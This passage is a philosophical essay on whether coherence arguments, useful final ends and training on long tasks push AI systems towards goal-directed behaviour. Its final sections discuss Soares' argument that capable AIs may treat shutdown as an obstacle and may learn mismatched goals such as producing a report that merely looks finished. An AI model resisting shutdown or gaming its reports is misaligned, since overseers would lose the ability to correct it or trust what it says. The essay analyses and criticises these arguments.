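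A child who buys three carousel rides ends up where she started with three fewer coins, but nobody has exploited her, because she wanted the rides. We can't call a sequence of trades a loss unless we know what the agent cares about, and the axioms don't specify that.

Gustafsson blocks the trick with a rule that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. He argues that it is irrational to care whether you could have got A more cheaply. The rule may be acceptable in a theory of rationality, but it doesn't help us predict what an AI will do, since an AI might care about exactly the differences the rule excludes.

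*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* offers a different answer. If modelling an agent as maximising a utility function is a *good idea*, and not merely possible, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person doing the modelling. The robot's utility function is only a list of its twitches, so we need to know what it will do before we can write the function down. But assuming that a chess program wants to win lets us predict its moves in positions nobody has seen before. This is a sensible way to separate the two cases, but it gives us no reason to expect that capable AIs will be more like the chess program.

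### Grace's reply, and what it assumes

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a coherent agent could do anything, but argues that we should ask what becomes more *likely*. Finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent has those preferences. If its actual preferences conflict, it may still have an incentive to change.

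Her example is an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The bot upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. The bot may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. Or it may have three preferences, for the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weigh them differently in each comparison. In that case it is giving away the user's money for nothing, and its own preference for the user to have more money is a reason to stop.

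She also imagines two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy where they are, while the couple in the second are stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same today, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

Grace guesses that reform of this kind usually makes an agent more goal-directed. An agent that will trade anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire an unrelated desire. So it keeps roughly the preferences it had and wastes less. Similarly, a company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans will get less done than if it had kept any one of them.

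All of this assumes that the agent already cares about outcomes or resources. The force Grace describes can make an agent that pursues goals inconsistently pursue them more effectively, but it can't give goals to an agent that has none. The gym bot has a reason to change because it wants its user to have money. A robot that doesn't care about money, energy or any other resource has no such reason. Grace accepts that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature without anything like preferences, and that an agent that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays is under no internal pressure to stop.

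It is unclear how strong the push towards coherence is. Grace points out that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though an AI that can edit itself, or whose developers can retrain it, might change much faster.

### Gaps in an agent's preferences

An agent can also lack a consistent ranking because it has no view about some pairs of options. Suppose the laboratory AI has found two catalysts. X is cheaper to make, Y produces less toxic waste, and the AI doesn't prefer either. It might be indifferent, in which case cutting the cost of X by £1 a tonne would make it prefer X. If it still has no preference after the cut, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. People seem to have such gaps too. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album probably still couldn't choose if a dollar were added to the egg.

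Completeness rules out gaps, and a money pump is supposed to show why an agent should avoid them. The AI has a gap between X and Y, and another between Y and X-minus, a version of X that costs £1 a tonne more. It starts with X and swaps it for Y, since it doesn't prefer X to Y. It then swaps Y for X-minus, since it doesn't prefer Y to X-minus either. It now has something worse than what it started with.

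But nothing in the AI's preferences forces it to make the second swap. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. The AI turned down X, so it refuses X-minus and keeps Y. It doesn't prefer X-minus to Y, so it loses nothing by following the policy.

Thornley argues that the policy could never make an agent act against its preferences, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent has given up X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy would make the agent act against its preferences if it ruled out Y for being worse than X and left only Z, which the agent likes even less than Y. But then both Y and Z are worse than X, and an agent with foresight would never have given up X.

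The AI with the spectrometers can get through Gustafsson's trap without paying only if it acts against one of its preferences. It could take B, but it would rather pay 1 unit and keep A. To keep A without paying, it would have to refuse C at the last offer, even though it prefers C to A. Gustafsson's money pump against such cycles doesn't assume completeness, so Thornley's argument doesn't undermine it. But as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's money pumps for full transitivity, independence and continuity do assume completeness.

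Gustafsson could object to the policy, because he assumes that only the options still ahead should affect what it is rational to choose, whereas Thornley's AI refuses X-minus because of something it turned down earlier. Philosophers dispute whether that is rational, but it seems quite feasible to build an AI that behaves this way, since a developer could simply have the system record what it has refused.

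A critic in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* finds completeness reasonable and asks for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system without it. The laboratory AI could be a modest example. Its developers might want a chemist to decide how much toxic waste is acceptable for a given saving, so the AI discards any catalyst that is worse than another on both cost and waste, and reports the rest. Such a system would be useful, but it is less clear that it would stay competitive if it had to make thousands of these trade-offs without a chemist.

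### Would advanced AI have to maximise expected utility?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects the argument that we should expect AI with roughly human cognitive abilities or better to behave as if it maximised expected utility. There is no money pump for continuity, and, for Shah's reason, we learn nothing from knowing that an AI maximises expected utility unless we know something about what it wants. Bales is more sympathetic than Thornley to the money pump for completeness, which he suspects works when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour.

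Most usefully, he questions whether a capable AI would avoid exploitation at all. Company boards are under heavy pressure to make good decisions, and many vote by majority. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. The board's preferences are cyclic, like those of the AI with the spectrometers, yet companies still use majority votes.

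Bales thinks this is because protection against money pumps is worth less than it seems. A money pump does no harm unless someone runs it, and that person has to know about the cycle and have the right goods to trade. Someone who wants to take advantage of an AI could also lie to it, and consistent preferences don't protect against lies. Developers would also have to put effort into protection that they could spend on making the AI better at chemistry or finance. And calculating expected utility exactly becomes computationally intractable if the AI distinguishes finely enough between possible states of the world, so it would have to approximate it.

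Bales does accept the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation will push AI towards behaving more like an expected-utility maximiser, especially in situations that it often meets and in which others might realistically exploit it. This seems right. If the laboratory AI buys reagents every day from suppliers who study its habits, its cyclic preferences among reagents probably won't last long, but an inconsistency in how it ranks things it never has to choose between could last indefinitely.

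### Whose reason is it to change?

Gustafsson says his argument doesn't aim to show that consistent preferences are *useful*. He holds that whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on whom it happens to meet, so an agent with cyclic preferences is irrational even if it never encounters a money pump. An observer who agrees has grounds for criticising the agent, but the agent may have no reason to do anything about its preferences.

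The loss gives the AI itself a reason only if the AI expects the loss and cares about what it would lose. The AI with the spectrometers does care about its budget, but it doesn't follow that it should change its preferences, because it could stop dealing with that supplier.

Changing also has a drawback by the AI's own standards. To break the cycle, it has to give up one of its three preferences, for example the one for C over A. Bales points out that a successor changed in this way would pay to get A instead of C, which the present AI would see as paying to make things worse. (He assumes that the AI cares about the outcome, regardless of which system brings it about.) The same problem arises whichever preference it gives up.

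Suppose the AI expects to face a simple choice between A and C 20 times, and getting C is worth 1 unit to it each time. It would then lose 20 units by changing. If it also expects to go through the full money pump ten times, losing 3 units each time, changing would save it 30 units and leave it better off overall. If it expects to go through the pump only twice, changing would save it 6 units, and it does better to stay inconsistent. In a footnote, Grace also doubts that an incoherent creature should necessarily want to reform by its own standards, though she guesses that in practice many would.

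The loss gives the twitching robot no reason to become more consistent. It can give an agent such a reason only if the agent already has something it wants to keep and no easier way to protect it.

An AI's owners may have a reason to change it even when the AI has no reason to change itself. Grace imagines someone who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI's preferences are consistent, but its owner has spent $15 on a ball she didn't think was worth $13.

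## Adopting a final end because it is useful

The laboratory AI has a reason to book a reactor, but only for as long as it needs one. It may also have a reason to make its existing preferences more consistent. Neither reason gives it a new final end, something to pursue for its own sake. A stronger claim is that an agent can have a reason to adopt a new final end because having that end would be useful. For example, the AI might find a catalyst sooner if it came to care about accurate records for their own sake.

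An agent can coherently adopt a final end because it is useful if it can have one reason for acquiring the end and another for pursuing it. The idea sounds contradictory because a final end is something an agent doesn't pursue for the sake of anything else. Philosophers have mostly developed this distinction with people in mind.

### Frankfurt's argument from boredom

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, first published in 1992, begins with the familiar idea that a means gets its value from the end it serves. Most people assume that value never flows the other way. Frankfurt (2000), in *Some Mysteries of Love*, calls this a mistake. It matters to us whether we attain our final ends, but it also matters to us that we have some. His argument goes roughly like this:

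1. Something is worth doing, from a person's point of view, only if it is or leads to something they want for its own sake.
2. So a person with no final ends has nothing worthwhile to do.
3. A person with nothing worthwhile to do will be badly bored.
4. People have a deep need to avoid boredom.
5. So having final ends is useful to people.

The first two steps concern how means depend on ends and would apply to any agent, but the claims about boredom concern human psychology. Frankfurt describes boredom as a loss of mental energy in which a person's attention slackens and they stop noticing differences between things. In the extreme case, they fall asleep. He regards the wish to avoid boredom as a form of self-preservation that keeps the mind active rather than the body alive. An agent that never got bored could accept the first two steps and have no use for a final end.

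If the argument works, some ends are more useful than others, and the most useful needn't be the one with the best outcome. Frankfurt imagines someone who could do a great deal of good by pressing a button. He thinks a life devoted to pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied work.

Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, doubts that anyone could lack final ends in the way Frankfurt describes. A man might go to work only to pay the rent, and pay the rent only to have somewhere to live, but it is hard to explain why he wants somewhere to live without reaching something he wants for its own sake. Frankfurt also says that useful activity is valuable to us in its own right, and if so, even this man values something for its own sake. Moran concludes that a life without final ends may be an incoherent idea rather than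 a bad life.

Moran also thinks Frankfurt uses "final end" in two senses: something pursued for its own sake, and an aim that organises a whole life. Someone can play tennis purely for its own sake and still play half-heartedly, or lose interest after a year, so a final end in the first sense won't necessarily give their life much direction. A final end in the second sense would, but Frankfurt would need a separate argument that people need one. Moran doubts they do, since many lives we admire have no single purpose.

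These objections are good, but they don't refute a more modest version of the argument. Even if everyone already has some final ends, a person who has only a few, and finds them dull, has a reason to acquire more absorbing ones.

### Kate becomes a surgeon

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) explains how someone could act on such a reason. His example is Kate, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides on surgery and goes to medical school, and in time she comes to value being a surgeon for its own sake.

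Schmidtz calls Kate's teenage goal a *maieutic* end, after the Greek word for midwifery. A maieutic end is one that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. He distinguishes it from three more familiar kinds:

| Kind of end | Example |
|---|---|
| Final | Running two miles just to be out running |
| Instrumental | Running two miles to be healthy |
| Constitutive | Running two miles because that is a way of getting some exercise |
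| Maieutic | Wanting to settle on a career |

Kate chose surgery because she wanted a career to pursue, but she now pursues it for its own sake. A surgeon who went into medicine for the prestige would lose her reason to operate if she stopped caring about prestige. Kate still has a reason to operate, even though she stopped looking for a career once she found one.

Schmidtz distinguishes valuing something from having it as a goal. A man values his car while it is parked safely on a hill, but he runs after it only if the brake fails. Likewise, Kate can still value having a career without trying to get one. Schmidtz uses this distinction to answer critics who might say that she is still pursuing surgery as a way of having a career, even if she no longer thinks about it.

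Schmidtz accepts that some people pursue their careers only to keep busy. Whether a particular person's reasons have changed is an empirical matter. His example is someone who cultivated a love of writing because it would help them get a university job. If they only ever wrote for the job, they should stop wanting to write when they retire, and it is hardly plausible that everyone would. Retirement is a similar test to guaranteeing the laboratory AI its score of 100 and seeing whether it carries on with the chemistry.

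Schmidtz's best evidence is about marriage. Kate also wanted someone to love, and came to love her husband. Suppose he dies. If her devotion had been a means of having someone to live for, it would now be useless, and she should drop it and look for someone else. People can't do this. Her devotion continues after it stops serving the purpose she acquired it for, so it must have become independent of that purpose.

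### A circle of ends

Schmidtz asks what justifies the maieutic ends themselves. He suggests that they all belong to one larger aim, finding things to live for. People who have things to live for have a stronger will to survive, so this aim serves survival. Once Kate has her career and her husband, her drive to survive is no longer just an instinct, because she needs to stay alive to operate on her patients and to be with him. Every end in the circle now has some justification, so none has to be taken as given.

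The circle still has to start somewhere, but Schmidtz compares its starting point to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than to the foundations of a building. His example of a starting point is the desire to survive, but a desire for happiness would also work, as would a desire to avoid boredom, which Frankfurt suggested.

Having things to live for helps people survive, but this is, as Schmidtz says, a fact about human psychology. The circle also doesn't show that Kate's ends are good, since a loyal gangster's ends might support each other just as well. Schmidtz claims only that choosing a final end can be rational because the choice serves other ends, and the circle seems sufficient to show that.

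It also gives Kate a way to compare careers, since some would give her more to live for than others. She loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it could never satisfy her wish to be good at what she does. A goal should also be hard enough to hold her attention. People who build model ships want the finished ship, but they would lose interest if it took only a moment to assemble. If two careers seem equally promising, she can sensibly pick one and hope to grow into it, just as someone who needs a car eventually has to buy one.

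By this standard, pleasure can be a poor choice of end. Schmidtz describes Bob, who thinks of being high on drugs as good in itself. Bob would enjoy being high, but it would make him worse at pursuing his other ends and less inclined to care about them. Other people would stop depending on him, and being needed is one of the main things that make people feel what they do matters.

### The paradox of hedonism

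Bob's drugs compete with his other ends, but pursuing pleasure can also be a problem for someone who wants nothing else. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that people get less pleasure when their desire for it becomes too dominant. A hunter who keeps checking how much he is enjoying himself doesn't get caught up in the chase, and so misses much of the enjoyment. Sidgwick called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism, though he didn't think it refuted hedonism. A sensible hedonist could respond by focusing on something other than pleasure for a while.

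There seem to be two ways that aiming at pleasure can undermine it. Monitoring an experience can spoil it, and some pleasures depend on wanting something other than pleasure. Schmidtz illustrates the second with Bob, who helps a woman across the road and tells her that he would rather a bus had hit her, but that he had to help her in order to feel good about himself. This is absurd, because if Bob really didn't care what happened to her, helping her wouldn't make him feel good.

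Neither mechanism applies to every pleasure. A warm bath is pleasant even to someone who cares only about pleasure, and it is still pleasant if they pay attention to it. So the paradox gives a hedonist a reason to acquire other ends only if the pleasures available without them are weaker or harder to get. A creature that could switch on intense pleasure directly would have much less reason to acquire them.

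Caring about things also brings disappointment. Suppose a man who is indifferent to cricket gets 1 unit of pleasure from watching a match. If he became a fan, he would get 5 units when his team won and −2 when it lost. If the team won half its matches, he would average 1.5 units and be happier as a fan. If it won only a third, he would average a third of a unit and be happier staying indifferent. Frankfurt makes the same point about love. An all-powerful being could safely love everything, but people can be hurt through what they love, so they have to be careful about what they love.

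### Railton's sophisticated hedonist

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton describes a *sophisticated* hedonist who has learned from the paradox. He wants to lead the happiest life he can, but unlike a naive hedonist, he doesn't insist on deciding what to do by asking which action will bring him the most happiness. If he would be happier with close friends, and close friendship requires caring about friends for their own sake, he lets himself become someone who cares about them that way.

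Railton compares him to a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach tells the player to devote himself to the game and think less about the result. He follows the advice because he wants to win, and if it works, he comes to care about the game for its own sake.

The sophisticated hedonist still has his original aim. According to Railton, he wouldn't go on living as he does if he thought it was incompatible with a happy life. Whether he values his friend for her own sake or as a means depends on how closely this condition controls what he does. Suppose the friendship gives him 10 units of happiness a month, and she occasionally needs a favour that takes away 3. If he worked out each time whether the favour would make him happier overall, she would probably notice, and he might lose the friendship. If he simply helps her, he keeps it. The condition applies to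 his being the kind of person who helps his friends, not to each favour. He would reconsider only if the friendship made him miserable for years, and by then he might find it hard to stop caring.

Kate's devotion to her dead husband is more independent than this, because it continues even when it brings her only grief. In general, the more readily an agent would drop an end that had stopped being useful, the less that end resembles a final end. But an agent that won't drop an end may go on making sacrifices for it long after the benefits have gone. Schmidtz thinks Kate accepts this risk because deep commitments give her more to live for than shallow ones would.

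Frankfurt denies that such love is selfish. Suppose a man tells a woman that loving her is what makes his life worth living. If she believes him, she won't conclude that he is using her. Loving her benefits him only if he really cares about her interests, so in this case selflessness is in his own interest.

### Taking up a goal in order to play

Coming to love a person or a profession takes years, but people who sit down to a board game can acquire a new goal in minutes. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, is trying to get a ball into a hole. The most efficient way would be to carry it there and drop it in, but he accepts the rule that he must use clubs, because that rule makes golf possible.

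C. Thi Nguyen builds on this in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). Some people play because they want to win, or want what winning brings. Others, in what Nguyen calls *striving play*, try to win because they want the struggle. Striving players choose an end for the sake of the means, which reverses the usual order. Twister shows that this happens. The funniest part is falling over, but it is funny only if the players were trying to stay up.

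A striving player has to be absorbed in winning while the game lasts, although winning isn't why she is playing. If her opponent offered to resign after two moves, she would be disappointed to win without much of a game. Nguyen calls such ends disposable, because the player stops caring about the points when the game is over.

Games are therefore good evidence that people can deliberately take up a goal because having it is useful, but weaker evidence that they can acquire a *final* end this way. During play, the player doesn't treat winning as a step towards anything else. But she sets the goal aside as soon as playing stops being worthwhile, for example if a child at the table starts to cry, so she is much less committed to winning than Kate is to surgery.

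### Can people decide to value something?

Suppose a collector offers £1 million to anyone who loves stamps for their own sake by Friday. This is an excellent reason to love stamps, but almost nobody could collect the money, because people can't start loving something just by deciding to. Frankfurt makes this part of his definition of love. He thinks love isn't reached by reasoning, and that sometimes we can't influence it at all. If final ends come from love, as he believes, an agent can have a good reason to acquire a final end but no way to acquire it.

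Moran replies that very little is under our immediate control in this sense. A man can't get to the office just by deciding to, since the train also has to run, but he is still responsible for getting there. People can influence what they care about in a similarly indirect way. The stamp enthusiast could join a club, learn the history of the postal service and spend her weekends with people who already love stamps. Schmidtz thinks many final ends develop like this, through habits that a person chose at the start. The student in his example is undecided about what to study but expects that she would come to find philosophy worthwhile in itself, which gives her a reason to choose it.

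So people can come to value something for itself because valuing it is useful, but this takes time and some luck, and it probably works best if they stop thinking about the benefit. Many people never choose an end this way. They become absorbed in something and discover later, if at all, that it was good for them. In those cases, the end's usefulness may justify having it without explaining how the person came to have it.

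An AI that could edit its own values, or ask its developers to, might not need to develop a new concern through practice, as a person might by spending weekends at the stamp club. Our laboratory AI could in principle acquire a concern for accurate records in an afternoon. It would then have to decide how strong to make this concern and whether to leave itself a way of removing it. The sophisticated hedonist faces the same problem, but the AI might be able to choose its answer precisely.

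### An agent with no ends at all

In each example, the agent already wants something before adopting the new end. Kate wanted a career before she wanted to be a surgeon, and the hedonist wanted pleasure before he wanted friends. Frankfurt's bored person seems to want relief from boredom for its own sake, which makes it a final end, although Frankfurt presents this person as having none. So the argument starts with an agent that already has one thin final end, and explains how it could acquire richer ones.

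In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) says that an agent that wanted nothing would have no reason to acquire an end. Something is important to a person only if it makes a difference, and the difference must itself be important. To avoid an endless regress, we have to reach something the person simply cares about. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, but only because the Greeks cared about their health. Someone completely indifferent to the world would have no reason to care about anything, because, as Frankfurt puts it, "No one can pull himself up by his own bootstraps". Schmidtz agrees in a footnote that his own argument doesn't apply to someone with no desire to live, unless they have another desire that can play the same role.

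Not all philosophers accept this. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls value-based theories, even an indifferent agent might have a reason to relieve someone's pain, because relieving pain is worthwhile regardless of what the agent wants. But this wouldn't be an *instrumental* reason, and it wouldn't help us predict what the agent will do, because the agent might fully understand us when we tell it about the reason and still be indifferent.

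Moran points out that an inquiry can start from what a person already cares about without being permanently bound by it, just as a scientist has to start from some existing beliefs but may later reject many of them. This seems right, and it fits Schmidtz's image of the launching pad, since an agent needs some ends to start from even if it doesn't keep them.

### Does the argument assume that usefulness is good?

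Someone content to be idle might find all this unpersuasive. O'Connor (2013) argues in *Idleness, Usefulness and Self-Constitution* that a long philosophical tradition assumes that useful activity is better than idleness, then presents this assumption as a requirement of reason. Kant considers a man with a talent who would rather enjoy himself than develop it. Kant admits that a whole society could live like this, but says that no rational being could *will* it, because a rational being wants all its capacities developed for the purposes they might serve. O'Connor objects that the capacities counted as useful depend on the society a person lives in, so Kant's "rational" requirement is really a social norm. Hegel similarly contrasts the educated person, who has acquired a need to be busy, with the lazy "barbarian", but doesn't explain what is wrong with working only when necessary.

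O'Connor directs the charge about usefulness mainly at Kant and Hegel. He accepts that Frankfurt doesn't make usefulness the test of whether someone is a properly formed person. He objects instead to Frankfurt's claim, made in other writings, that a life of passing desires, with nothing the person cares about, has no continuing subject. O'Connor thinks this wrongly treats idle experience as belonging to nobody.

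When Frankfurt writes, in his argument about final ends, that people need to have something genuinely useful to do, he means useful for something the person cares about. John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Buying a notebook to record his count is useful to him in Frankfurt's sense, even though society has no use for the count. Frankfurt's argument therefore doesn't depend on the work ethic that O'Connor finds in Kant.

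However, O'Connor's description of idleness casts doubt on the premise that people with nothing worthwhile to do will be badly bored. He describes idleness as restful and pleasant, with a feeling of freedom and drift and at most a vague sense of purpose. He also quotes a passage from Kierkegaard in which the Olympian gods are idle, happy and not bored. If some people can live like that, they don't need final ends to escape boredom. How many people can is an empirical question, which psychologists have tried to answer by giving people nothing to do.

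Schmidtz's argument is less open to objection because he doesn't claim that everyone must have the same reason to acquire ends. He says only that his circle of ends could happen, not that everyone's ends develop that way.

### Learners that do better with a different reward

Schmidtz remarks in passing that organisms whose only instinct was to replicate would not be good at replicating. Animals do better if they also want food, sex and survival. Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a very similar problem, in which a designer has a measure of success in mind and must choose a reward signal for a learning agent. A bounded agent, which has limited time, memory or computing power for deciding what to do, may score better on the designer's measure when it is rewarded for something else than when it is rewarded for the measure itself.

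Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg set this out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Let $F(h)$ be the designer's score for an agent's whole history $h$. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected score when the agent learns from it:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h) \mid \text{the agent learns from } r\right]$$

The agent never sees $F$. It learns only from $r$.

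In one of their experiments, a simulated animal lived on a 6-by-6 grid with a box in each of two corners. To eat, it had to find a closed box, open it, and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. Its score was the number of times it ate. In one version, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. An animal rewarded only for eating could learn nothing about boxes during that time, because it was never rewarded. The researchers searched many possible rewards for those that led to the most eating. The best ones also rewarded the animal for opening boxes, although opening a box added nothing to its score. Animals with this reward practised on the empty boxes and ate more once the food appeared.

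Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) that a well-chosen reward can make up for an agent's limits. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory robot can run 8 experiments a day with a clean reactor. Cleaning it in the evening takes as long as one experiment. Each time the robot skips the cleaning, it can run 2 fewer experiments the next day, and the loss builds up until it next cleans. The designer wants as many experiments as possible in a five-day week. The designer can give the robot 1 point for each experiment and nothing for cleaning, or 1 point for each experiment and 1.5 points for each evening's cleaning.

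| How far ahead the robot plans | Reward | Experiments in the week |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of the day | Experiments only | 20 |
| To the end of the day | Experiments and cleaning | 35 |
| To the end of the week | Experiments only | 36 |
| To the end of the week | Experiments and cleaning | 35 |

The short-sighted robot never cleans if it is rewarded only for experiments, because it doesn't look ahead to the day when a clean reactor would help. When it is also rewarded for cleaning, it cleans every evening and runs 15 more experiments. The robot that plans for the whole week doesn't need a reward for cleaning. Without one, it cleans on the first four evenings and skips the last.

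The bonus also has to be limited to once a day. Otherwise the robot would clean all day and run no experiments, since cleaning takes as long as an experiment and earns more points. This is the danger of treating a means as an end, as with the manager who rewards each completed experiment.

The robot resembles Schmidtz's organisms more than it resembles Kate. Kate had her own reason to find a career. The robot likes cleaning because its designer gave it a reward for cleaning, and helping with the experiments was the designer's reason, not the robot's. The robot can also keep the reward after the designer's reason for it is gone. Suppose the designer upgrades the robot so that it plans for the whole week but leaves the cleaning bonus in place. The designer now gets one fewer experiment a week because of the bonus, but the robot has no reason to get rid of it. Cleaning on the last evening earns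 1.5 points and an extra experiment would earn only 1, so cleaning is still the better choice by the robot's own reward.

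## Why long and difficult tasks favour goal-directed systems

The short-sighted laboratory robot cleaned its reactor only when its designer rewarded it for cleaning, because it couldn't look ahead to the next day. But an agent that can look further ahead has far too many plans to examine.

Suppose the laboratory AI has to make 12 decisions in a row to produce and test a catalyst, with 10 options each time. There are $10^{12}$ possible plans, and examining them all at a million a second would take nearly twelve days. If the AI sets itself three subgoals, it can plan each stretch separately: a metal powder after three decisions, a coated support after six and a working test rig after nine. That leaves four stretches of three decisions, each with 1,000 possible sequences. The AI then has to examine only about 4,000 sequences, which takes four thousandths of a second at the same speed.

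If a task has $n$ steps with $b$ options at each, there are $b^n$ plans. Subgoals that split it into $k$ equal stretches reduce the number of sequences to

$$k \, b^{n/k}$$

Subgoals reduce the search more when the task is longer. Examining every plan for a task with 24 decisions would take about 32 billion years at the same speed. If the AI used seven subgoals, it would examine 8,000 sequences, only twice as many as before.

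### When subgoals mislead

These figures assume that the AI already knows which subgoals to choose, but it can manage with less knowledge. If it has 100 candidates for each of the three subgoals, it can search onwards from every candidate. That means 1,000 sequences in the first stretch and 100,000 in each of the other three, which is still only 301,000 in total. But if the best route passes through none of the candidates, the AI won't find it.

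Subgoals can also lead to bad choices when the stretches depend on each other. Suppose the AI can make its metal powder for £500 by a method that leaves traces of sulphur, or for £700 by a cleaner one. The sulphur damages the catalyst and adds £900 to the cost of the last stretch. An AI that looks only for the cheapest powder picks the £500 method and ends up paying £1,400. It could avoid this by making sulphur-free powder its subgoal, but it would need to know something about the last stretch to choose that subgoal.

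### Why limited reasoners settle on intentions

An agent with limited time also has to stop deliberating at some point. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that this is one reason people need intentions as well as desires. The laboratory AI might want to test both iron and cobalt. Once it *intends* to test iron on Thursday, it can treat the question as settled unless it finds a reason to reconsider. It can order the iron, and it can turn down a request to borrow the reactor on Thursday without reviewing the whole plan.

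Suppose that reconsidering the choice of iron takes the AI an hour, and that finding a better plan would save it ten. Ordinarily, the chance of finding a better plan is 5%, so reconsidering saves half an hour on average, which is less than the hour it takes. After a surprising test result, the chance might be 30%, and the average saving rises to three hours. A good policy is therefore to keep intentions fixed most of the time and reconsider them after learning something surprising. An agent that could reconsider everything instantly would have much less need for settled intentions, though it might still want them so that others could rely on it.

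Bratman's argument and the arithmetic of subgoals both explain why a limited agent should have goals that last for a while, but neither explains why it should have a goal that outlasts the task.

### A plan that nobody can write in advance

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in 2023 that success at long tasks goes together with wanting things. His argument runs roughly as follows:

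1. The world is large and complicated, so a long task will run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. Nobody can write a plan in advance that covers them all.
3. A system that reliably succeeds therefore has to work out new responses along the way.
4. Those responses have to keep leading back to the same outcome, or the system will wander off towards something else.
5. A system that keeps returning to the same outcome, whatever gets in its way, behaves as though it wants that outcome.

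Suppose the laboratory AI runs 30 experiments, each with five possible results. A plan with a separate branch for every sequence of results would be too big, with nearly $10^{21}$ branches. A short rule can cover many branches at once, as a thermostat's rule covers every possible sequence of temperatures, but only for the kinds of surprise its author anticipated. If the supplier goes bankrupt in the second week, a rule about temperatures and yields is no help, and the system has to work out again how to get a catalyst.

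By "wanting", Soares means only the behaviour in the last step. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the system, or whether it feels anything. He finds the link between this behaviour and success at long tasks almost tautological. Defining "wanting" this way makes the argument hard to deny, but limits what follows from it. For example, a system that wants a catalyst in this sense might still let its owners change its goal.

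Critics pressed this point in the discussion that followed. Suppose the laboratory AI consists of a language model and a short script. Each morning the script gives the model a prompt containing the aim (a cheaper catalyst), a record of what has happened so far, and a request for the next step. The model keeps no memory from the day before. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the model suggests another. The system works towards a cheaper catalyst for a month, but if someone changes one line of the script overnight, it will work just as well towards a better paint the next day. People can therefore control this system's goal, whereas many arguments about dangerous AI assume that they can't control an AI's goals.

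So a system needs a persistent target to finish the month's work, but that target could be in the script. Whether it is also in the model depends on how training has changed the model.

A system can overcome one kind of obstacle and do nothing about another. A chess program can win whatever moves its opponent makes, but it doesn't respond if the opponent tips over the board. A laboratory AI might likewise keep working around failed reactions but do nothing to stop someone switching it off. Soares expects that systems able to handle enough unfamiliar obstacles will treat a shutdown as another obstacle. This seems more likely for an AI that has learned to deal with bankrupt suppliers and locked doors than for one that has only ever adjusted temperatures, but it is a prediction about how skills generalise and doesn't follow from the definition of wanting.

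### What training on hard tasks rewards

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, develop the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Learning to Want*, a page on the book's website, claims that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things, in the same behavioural sense.

Training on long tasks favours persistence much more strongly than training on short tasks does. Suppose a project has 20 obstacles, and the developers reward the AI only if it finishes. One version of the AI has a 10% chance of giving up at each obstacle, and another has a 1% chance. The first finishes about 12% of its projects and the second about 82%, so the second is rewarded nearly seven times as often. If each project had only one obstacle, they would finish 90% and 99%, and would be rewarded almost equally often.

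This argument depends on developers training AIs to carry out projects. A model trained only to answer questions might learn to answer very hard ones without any pressure to persist, just as the human visual system does a lot of useful work without pursuing goals.

Soares separately claims, with less argument, that the AI need not want what its developers trained it to do. He compares training to evolution. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them, and wanting these things led them to have many descendants. Humans later invented birth control, though an observer of those early humans might have concluded that they were trying to spread their genes.

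The laboratory AI might likewise finish training wanting a catalyst, a chemist's approval, or a report that looks finished. Any of these goals could make it persist through 20 obstacles, so the pressure towards persistence doesn't favour one over another. Soares thinks training is very unlikely to produce the exact goal the developers intended. The analogy makes a mismatch plausible, but is weaker evidence that the mismatch will go unnoticed. As a commenter pointed out, the Kahun papyrus, an Egyptian medical text from about 1850 BCE, contains recipes for contraceptives, so a careful observer could have spotted the mismatch thousands of years before the pill. Developers can look for mismatches too, as with the editable score file.

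### Is "wanting" the wrong word?

Some critics think it is a mistake to describe computers this way. In *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out that a computer only follows simple instructions. The results can be too complex for anyone to understand, but that isn't evidence of desire. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he writes, that is a property of its training and not a sign of independent agency.

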